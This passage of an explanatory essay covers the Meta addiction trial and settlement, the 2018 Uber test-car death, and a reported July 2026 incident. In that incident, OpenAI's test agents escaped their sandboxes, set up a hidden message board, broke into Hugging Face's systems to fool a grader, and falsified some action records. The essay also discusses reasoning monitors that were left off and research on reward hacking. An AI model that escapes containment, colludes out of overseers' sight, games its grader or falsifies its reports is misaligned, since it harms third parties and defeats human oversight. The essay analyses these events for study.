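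According to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, K.G.M.'s lawyers needed to prove only that social media was a "substantial factor" in harming her, not that it was the only cause of her difficulties or even the main one. The defence might well be right that she would have been unhappy without Instagram, but the jury could still find in her favour. Evidence of trauma can support either side, because a troubled child may be more easily harmed by an app that is hard to put down.

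Nobody could observe how her childhood would have gone without infinite scroll, so the jury had to infer the design's effect from testimony, company documents and expert opinion about one person. Two of the twelve jurors were not persuaded.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". She ruled that the jury had enough evidence to decide as it did, and did not make a separate finding that Instagram made K.G.M. ill.

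Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and AP (2026) report that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. K.G.M.'s case was the first of several test cases in Los Angeles meant to guide the settlement of thousands of similar claims, and it is still the only one to have reached a verdict. Another plaintiff settled with three of the companies and dropped the claims against Meta. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that a trial over two other teenagers' claims ended on 2 November, two days before opening statements, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle.

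### Whether design can be separated from content

Many people who dislike Meta think the verdict is dangerous. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would be addicted to it. Masnick concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit about design is really about content. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, likewise calls the line between design and decisions about publishing other people's posts "illusory".

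If they are right, the consequences go well beyond Meta, because every search engine ranks results and every forum sorts its threads. If a court can treat those choices as product design, anybody harmed by something they read could sue over how the site displayed it. Large companies can afford to defend such suits, but a small forum might close, or remove lawful posts that some readers find helpful, on subjects like drugs and eating disorders. Goldman also notes that the people who benefit from social media had no voice in the trial.

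In *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, Casey Newton of Platformer reverses the thought experiment. He imagines a feed that still has all its posts about self-harm and eating disorders, but where users must tap a button to see each new post, videos don't play automatically, and no notifications are sent. Newton thinks it is obvious that fewer people would be harmed.

Both thought experiments are convincing, and they are compatible because content and design can each pass the but-for test for the same harm, just as a fire needs both fuel and air. Masnick's example shows that design alone is not enough to cause harm, but it doesn't show that design contributes nothing.

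A court would still have to decide which features it can regulate without regulating speech. Turning off notifications after midnight doesn't change any posts. Ranking is much harder to separate from content, because its purpose is to determine which posts people see. When Facebook gave comments more weight in 2018, its formula didn't mention politics, but the political content of its feeds still changed. A court order to change the ranking would also affect speech, even if the judge had never looked at a post.

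Courts differ on where Section 230's protection ends. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously allowed the state to sue Meta over features alleged to addict children, becoming the first state high court to consider whether Section 230 bars such claims, according to CP24's *Meta must face youth addiction lawsuit by Massachusetts, court rules* (2026). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had reasoned differently in an earlier case against TikTok. It held that recommendations are the platform's own speech, and Section 230 protects a company only from liability for other people's speech, according to Mass Law Blog.

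If a recommendation counts as the company's own speech, the company loses the protection of Section 230 but can defend itself under the First Amendment. The US Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that the amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to carry and promote under its own content standards. The Court expressly did not decide whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement comes close to that description, but real platforms also apply content rules, so the constitutional question remains open.

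### The states' trial and the settlement with Meta

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. They were among 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023. Meta had warned in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought a penalty that large was unlikely, if not impossible.

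The trial lasted about a week. Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on 26 August, the day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified and before Zuckerberg was called. It will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. WYSO's *Lights out, Instagram off?* (2026) reports that Texas negotiated another $1 billion separately, which is why some accounts give a total of $18 billion. There was no verdict, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The deal still needed the court's approval when the California Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

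Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will also silence most notifications at night and during school hours, and hide the number of likes.

The ranking of the feed changes much less. Meta can keep its personalised recommendations but must let teenagers choose a chronological feed instead. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University, who called this a "major missed opportunity" because few people change a default and the option covers only the home feed. Rosenblat would have preferred a feed that users could shape by choosing topics and people. The 2020 experiment supports some of this criticism. Its chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but it also showed them more content from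 untrustworthy sources.

Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that the states used pressure to get restrictions they could not have imposed by law. The settlement requires Meta to reduce teenagers' exposure to "age inappropriate content", which includes gambling and "risky stunts". A federal appeals court had already preliminarily blocked a California law that restricted showing like counts to minors. To find out who is under 18, Meta must collect information about everybody, which makes it harder for adults to use the platforms anonymously.

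The states can answer that Meta signed freely and had excellent lawyers. That is a reasonable answer as far as Meta is concerned, but its users gave up something without being asked. The objection is strongest for the content rules and the age checks, and much weaker for the block on night-time notifications, which treats all posts alike.

### A poor measure, or a conflict of interest

Meta may have pursued engagement for revenue rather than as a proxy for what people wanted. The company earns most of its money from advertising, and people who stay longer see more advertisements. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified in Oakland that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety and concentrated on how often and how long people used its products. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people while they are away from its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches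 $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

On that view, the ranking system did what it was trained to do and what its owner wanted. The harm came from a conflict between the company's interests and its users' interests, and a more accurate measure of engagement would increase the harm.

Zuckerberg replied, in testimony at the K.G.M. trial, that people would not keep using a product they found bad (recounted in The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). If so, the interests of company and user largely coincide. People ordinarily assume this about most products, and the assumption is fair for a restaurant but less safe for something that forms a habit. In a randomised experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some people to cut their social media use and gave others a tool for limiting it. They reported in *Digital Addiction* that use stayed lower after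 the payments ended, and that people given the tool chose to restrict themselves. Using a model fitted to these results, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

The estimate depends on the model, and it attributes less than a third of use to lapses of self-control. Still, it means that the time people spend on a platform overstates how much they value it, even if the company wants to please them.

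Short-term engagement can also mislead a company about its own interests. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Meta's analytics team, describes a Facebook test that sent some users far fewer notifications. Their use of the app fell at first, then recovered over about a year and ended up higher than before. A team that judged the change after a few weeks would have abandoned it. In a case like this, short-term engagement is a poor proxy even for a company that cares only about profit, and fixing that also helps the user.

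One way to tell a poor measure from a conflict of interest is to look at what a company does once it knows about the harm. If the measure was an honest mistake, the company should fix it even if the fix hurts its business. Facebook's record is mixed. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting political and health posts for their predicted reshares, after its researchers identified the problem. But the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the count of "meaningful social interactions". Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero three years after introducing the five-point weight, and this did not reduce user activity.

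Facebook probably had a poor measure of what users wanted in 2018 and a conflict of interest by 2020. Zuckerberg had publicly predicted that the new weights would reduce the time people spent on Facebook, which suggests that time was not the company's only goal, although the Journal also reported that it had been worried about a decline in comments and sharing. Two years later, its executives had their own researchers' findings and were weighing a known harm against an engagement metric. By then the company needed a reason to accept lower engagement, not a better way to measure what users wanted.

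Competition gives platforms less reason to make themselves easier to put down, because one that does may lose its teenagers to another. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, used this argument after the settlement to call on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits. The argument suits Meta, but the states partly accepted it and made about $5 billion of the settlement money depend on other platforms joining. If those platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and the night-time block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

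## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Experimental software from Uber's self-driving division was driving the car, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. Much of the harm in the health-care, chatbot and social media cases came from a number that a system had been built to predict or raise, but that explains less of what happened in Tempe.

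The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows almost second by second what the software did and which parts of that behavior engineers had chosen.

### The last six seconds

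The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where it would go. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | Herzberg classed as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
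| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating | Not moving, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
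| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. The wrong labels were harmful mainly because of a second fault: whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The software needed at least two positions to work out which way something was moving, so after each change Herzberg appeared to be standing still.

When the software kept the same label for her a little longer, it combined her recent positions with a typical goal for that type of object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, so it predicted that she would pass beside the car. It had no typical goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Even labeling her correctly as a pedestrian would have helped only if the label had lasted long enough for the software to measure her walking speed.

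The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds she had moved too far into the lane for that, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. As Uber had programmed it to do in this situation, the software held off braking for one second while it checked whether the danger was real and gave the operator a chance to act. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

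After that second had passed, the software could brake hard only if doing so would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the one-second delay, the best-known detail of the crash, would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). At that rate, braking would take 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but the car had only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking immediately within these limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph.

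### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

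Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. That was enough time to avoid her or hit her at low speed because Volvo's system braked harder, and because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear.

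Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system had priority, so the conflict was real but could have been solved before the crash.

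### How much a proxy explains

Uber intended the car to drive safely. It told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Vision Systems Design's *Software reportedly at fault in Uber’s fatal self-driving accident* (2018) describes a trade-off between cautious software, which gives a slow, jerky ride, and less cautious software, which gives a smooth ride but will occasionally ignore a real object.

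A smooth ride is therefore a proxy for good driving that is easy to overvalue. Suppose software commands hard braking 1,000 times and is wrong 990 times. Suppressing the braking prevents 990 jolts that any passenger would notice, but also slows the response to ten real dangers. A short demonstration ride will probably include no real danger, so the passenger sees only the improvement.

Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that, according to employees and internal documents, Uber's autonomous driving division turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for around April 2018. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* argues that the project's future depended on that ride. The NTSB's findings don't mention the ride, so the evidence for this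 motive is much weaker than the evidence about the software.

Fewer false alarms also make a car safer, since a driver behind may not expect a sudden stop. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action can be reasonable in experimental software. It objected to combining this with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, because even late braking can make an impact less severe.

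After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and let the braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which leaves more time to check a hazard, so the trade-off may still have existed at 45 mph.

The wish for a smooth ride explains why the car didn't brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds, but not why the software took the previous 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Volvo's simulations suggest that braking hard even in those last 1.2 seconds might have saved Herzberg. Discarding an object's history was a bad design that did nothing to make the ride smoother. Leaving out jaywalkers was a strange omission, because Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to expect them. According to the two companies, the Volvo system was off for technical reasons.

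Data recovered from the car show that the software kept tracking Herzberg and kept predicting the wrong path. In May 2018, before those data were recovered, Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw* relayed a partly wrong claim by The Information that the software had detected her and decided it didn't need to react, as it might with a plastic bag.

Engineers programmed most of this behaviour, including the rules on suppression, braking limits and lost histories, so "it did what it was trained to do" does not describe those rules. Object recognition in such cars is usually learned, and it failed here, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber had trained it towards the wrong target. The failure looks like a malfunction, made worse by a design that did not allow for a person crossing mid-block. It can be explained without reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation.

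When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalking, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her and stopped in time. Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, so the test favored the new software. Still, the result suggests that better prediction would have made the argument over emergency braking unnecessary.

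### The operator and automation complacency

All of Uber's design choices relied on somebody watching the road. The NTSB found that Vasquez had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. In the last three minutes or so, she looked down 23 times. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

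An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to stop watching it properly, usually because it fails so rarely that they stop expecting trouble. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and shipping, and it gets worse as the automation gets better. Vasquez, the test car's safety driver, had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

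Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which the company said allowed it to put more test cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change doubled the miles Uber could log with the same two people, and that a safety driver emailed the head of the division about the change. Miles are another proxy, here for progress, and they count the same whether or not anyone is paying attention. Uber's managers pursued this number, although the software was not trained on it.

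The cars also had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones in less than a year. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked a recording of Vasquez. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well, and called this automation complacency too.

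### What the safety board concluded

The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and had no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency. The NTSB put all of this down to a poor safety culture.
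- Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, without experience in safety management. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) describes a leaked email that had warned top managers about frequent accidents involving the cars.

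Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested with a person on board. Uber never had to submit an application or explain how it would keep its operators attentive. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only invited developers to describe their safety practices and did not evaluate what they submitted. By 2019, 16 companies had submitted a description, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

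Stricter oversight can also be subject to Goodhart's law if regulators rely on a poor proxy for safety. California required companies to report each year how often a human or the system itself had switched off the automated driving. The NTSB cites critics who warned that a developer could lower this number by making the software slower to give up control, which would leave it driving in situations it couldn't handle.

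The city of Tempe was responsible for part of the setting. Herzberg crossed from a median that had a brick path resembling a walkway, though signs there prohibited crossing. After her death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing at length how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the cause. There is some tension in the findings, which treat Vasquez's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. But a risk can be predictable across a workforce and still leave each person some choice. The weakness is in the format, which ranks factors as "probable cause" or "contributing" when each may have been necessary for the death. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but few people who read a headline will know that.

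### Who was punished

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney replied in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The letter, dated 4 March 2019, gave no reasons. The NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture more than eight months later.

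The case against Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, which charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the hearing she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

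Her lawyers also disputed what she had been looking at. They said the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If so, her distraction was connected to her job and Uber was more responsible for it, though looking away was no less dangerous. She had earlier told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed she had not touched it.

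Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime, but Uber also faced consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and in 2020 the company announced the sale of its self-driving division to a start-up called Aurora, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

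### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest person protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely. No instrument in the control room directly showed how much cooling water there was, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a clogging problem for weeks.

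Elish mentions the Tempe crash in her introduction, written before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and much of what followed fits her idea. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, although Uber had designed the car to leave hard emergencies to its operator without alerting her when one started. Uber had also removed her colleague from the car, left her with a task that people are known to do badly, and hardly checked whether she was doing it.

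The comparison with Three Mile Island is weaker on control. The operators there were trying to do their jobs with false information, while Vasquez had a clear view through the windscreen and a brake pedal that would have overridden the software at once. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could be expected to respond instantly, but she didn't need to, because the NTSB estimated that she had two to four seconds to respond.

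There is a good case for holding her responsible. She had three weeks of training, which covered jaywalkers and the software's limits, and she knew that Uber banned phones. It is understandable that someone becomes complacent and lets their mind wander after an hour of empty road. Looking away for 26 seconds at 45 mph is harder to excuse, and other road users had not agreed to that risk. Excusing every supervisor of a machine because the work is tedious would also remove one reason to do it well.

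The blame that fell on Vasquez was incomplete rather than misplaced, so it does not meet Elish's definition. Convicting her did nothing about the missing safety department or the unwatched recordings, and the next operator would have faced the same temptation. The NTSB avoided this mistake by investigating everyone involved. Elish's crumple zone describes the criminal proceedings much better than the safety investigation.

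### Oversight in 2025 and 2026

Federal oversight has since moved towards collecting crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, under an order it relaxed in 2025. The national scheme it proposed in January 2025 for reviewing vehicles with these systems would have been voluntary.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo recalled its software that December. In January 2026, the NTSB also began investigating Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The car in Atlanta had no safety operator on board, so investigators had to start with the software and the company that released it.

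## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in

Training on a flawed score probably contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, though it explains little about the Tempe crash eight years earlier. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

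OpenAI published its account on 26 August, in a technical report and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices to produce it.

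### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent is given a piece of software with a specified weakness and must produce a working attack that uses it. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI runs tests like this to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it turns off some of the protections that customers' models have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and was supposed to work alone.

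The sandboxes shared one service, from which agents could download software packages. On 8 July agents began using it to leave messages for one another, and flaws in the service also gave them a route to the internet. There they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own software to spread through its systems.

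About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, played a smaller part, and one copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

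These agents write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could read why some joined the attack. Many recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was arguably unauthorised, then added, "Could be risky. Yet goal solution." Others refused and left, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined it. That rate is a poor estimate of what a typical agent would do, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and these 533 had already spent hours among others that were looking for ways to cheat.

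### A check that the grader never made

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. They would have passed if they had simply submitted those flags.

They held back because ExploitGym's published paper describes a second requirement, that the agent must have found the flag by using the intended weakness. The agents concluded that OpenAI's scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. Many also thought their tasks were impossible, in which case no honest record could pass. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and hoped to find clues in other people's ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

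OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only for the flag. The agents attacked another company to get around an additional check that did not exist, and OpenAI confirms that the attack earned them no points.

The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI mainly describes them looking for solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they were mostly trying to understand the scorer. METR's reading fits better with the finding in both reports that most agents already had the right flag. However, METR's evidence is limited because it relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

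METR also found that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases it saw were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

Submitting a generated flag would have been a clear case of reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face earned no reward, so it fits *reward-seeking* better, because the agents acted on a false belief about their grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can do either without the other. For example, a model that could cheat on a coding test but doesn't because it thinks the grader would catch it is reward-seeking, even though its behaviour looks perfect.

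A stricter scorer would not have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had made the second check, the agents would have been right about the obstacle they faced and would have had more to gain by attacking. If they had known the scorer was lax, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone and given OpenAI a badly inflated measurement of what its model could do.

### What training had rewarded

An evaluation measures a model without changing it, so the agents can't have learned this behaviour from their July scores. OpenAI looked for its origin in the training of its internal model. During one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed beyond their permitted bounds. They searched for hidden files and grading code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Sometimes this worked and the agent was rewarded, so training made the behaviour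 more likely.

OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a simulated social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received full credit. The proxy objective was a finished task, and the training target was a check of the result that didn't cover how the agent achieved it. Another agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was also rewarded.

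The social media task was also broken, meaning that an agent could not complete it using only the tools provided. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended. On a broken task, an agent can earn a reward only by going out of bounds.

The message board had a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool improvised their own channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level over the training run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

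OpenAI says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. Rising rates during training are good evidence that the model was learning the behaviour, but they don't show that the attack wouldn't have happened otherwise, and OpenAI has not described retraining the model without the flawed tasks. Nobody outside the company has checked this explanation, because the agreed scope of METR's investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

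### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, since it isn't always clear whether a given weakness can be exploited. An agent that correctly reported that a task was impossible would have failed it, just like an agent that did nothing. Kalai and colleagues criticized benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know." The same criticism applies here, but the stakes are much higher because these agents could take actions as well as guess.

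OpenAI also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to end up on the message board. It is hard to tell how much the impossibility of the tasks mattered in itself, because an agent that can't finish also keeps running for longer. Impossible tasks and extended reasoning would have been dangerous together in any case. OpenAI is now training with graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

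### The protections OpenAI left off

OpenAI had a good reason to leave off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work. With them on, the test could not have measured what the model was capable of.

That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because watching an agent think doesn't lower its score. OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning and flags suspicious plans. It used this software on many of its training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company has improved the system since then, knowing what to look for. But the agents wrote about their plans very openly, so even a cruder monitor would have had plenty to detect.

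The test agents also lacked the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's products use to restrict a model's behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding these reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

That is a large effect, but it would not reduce the chance of an incident by the same factor. If 20,000 agents are running and each has a 5% chance of trying to break out, about 1,000 will try. If that chance were a hundred times lower, about 10 still would, and when agents share a message board, a method that works for one is available to all the others.

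### Warnings in May and June

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who later had to decide what to do did not learn of this.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials and closed the routes it knew about, but the people leading the response did not realize the agents had been talking to one another. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

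Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data had been affected. On 20 July it discovered its part in the attack, after an alarm about a different intrusion had led its investigators to credentials stolen from Hugging Face. It went public a day later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company had been unaware of the breach for a week. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

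The decision to resume testing was a but-for cause of the attack, which would not have happened without those runs. It seems fair to guess that better-informed leaders would have decided differently. The actual leaders treated the July crash as a security hole to close, but anyone who knew about the message board would have had reason to ask why the agents kept looking for holes.

### Whether cheating in training becomes a wider habit

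Researchers have tried to find out whether a model that learns to cheat on badly made coding tasks cheats only on similar tasks or learns something more general.

In an influential 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic fine-tuned a model on invented documents about reward hacking, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that the model misbehaved across all of the study's evaluations, including ones that had nothing to do with passing tests. It sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share its developers' aims. Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and wording the training instructions to permit exploiting the score, which is called "inoculation prompting".

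Later work has made that result look less general. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce it with open models of several sizes and got consistent reward hacking, but not consistent misbehaviour elsewhere. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* describes models that learn to hack through reinforcement learning alone, without the preparatory documents, and do not go badly wrong in other ways. Part of the 2025 effect may therefore have depended on what the model had already read about cheating.

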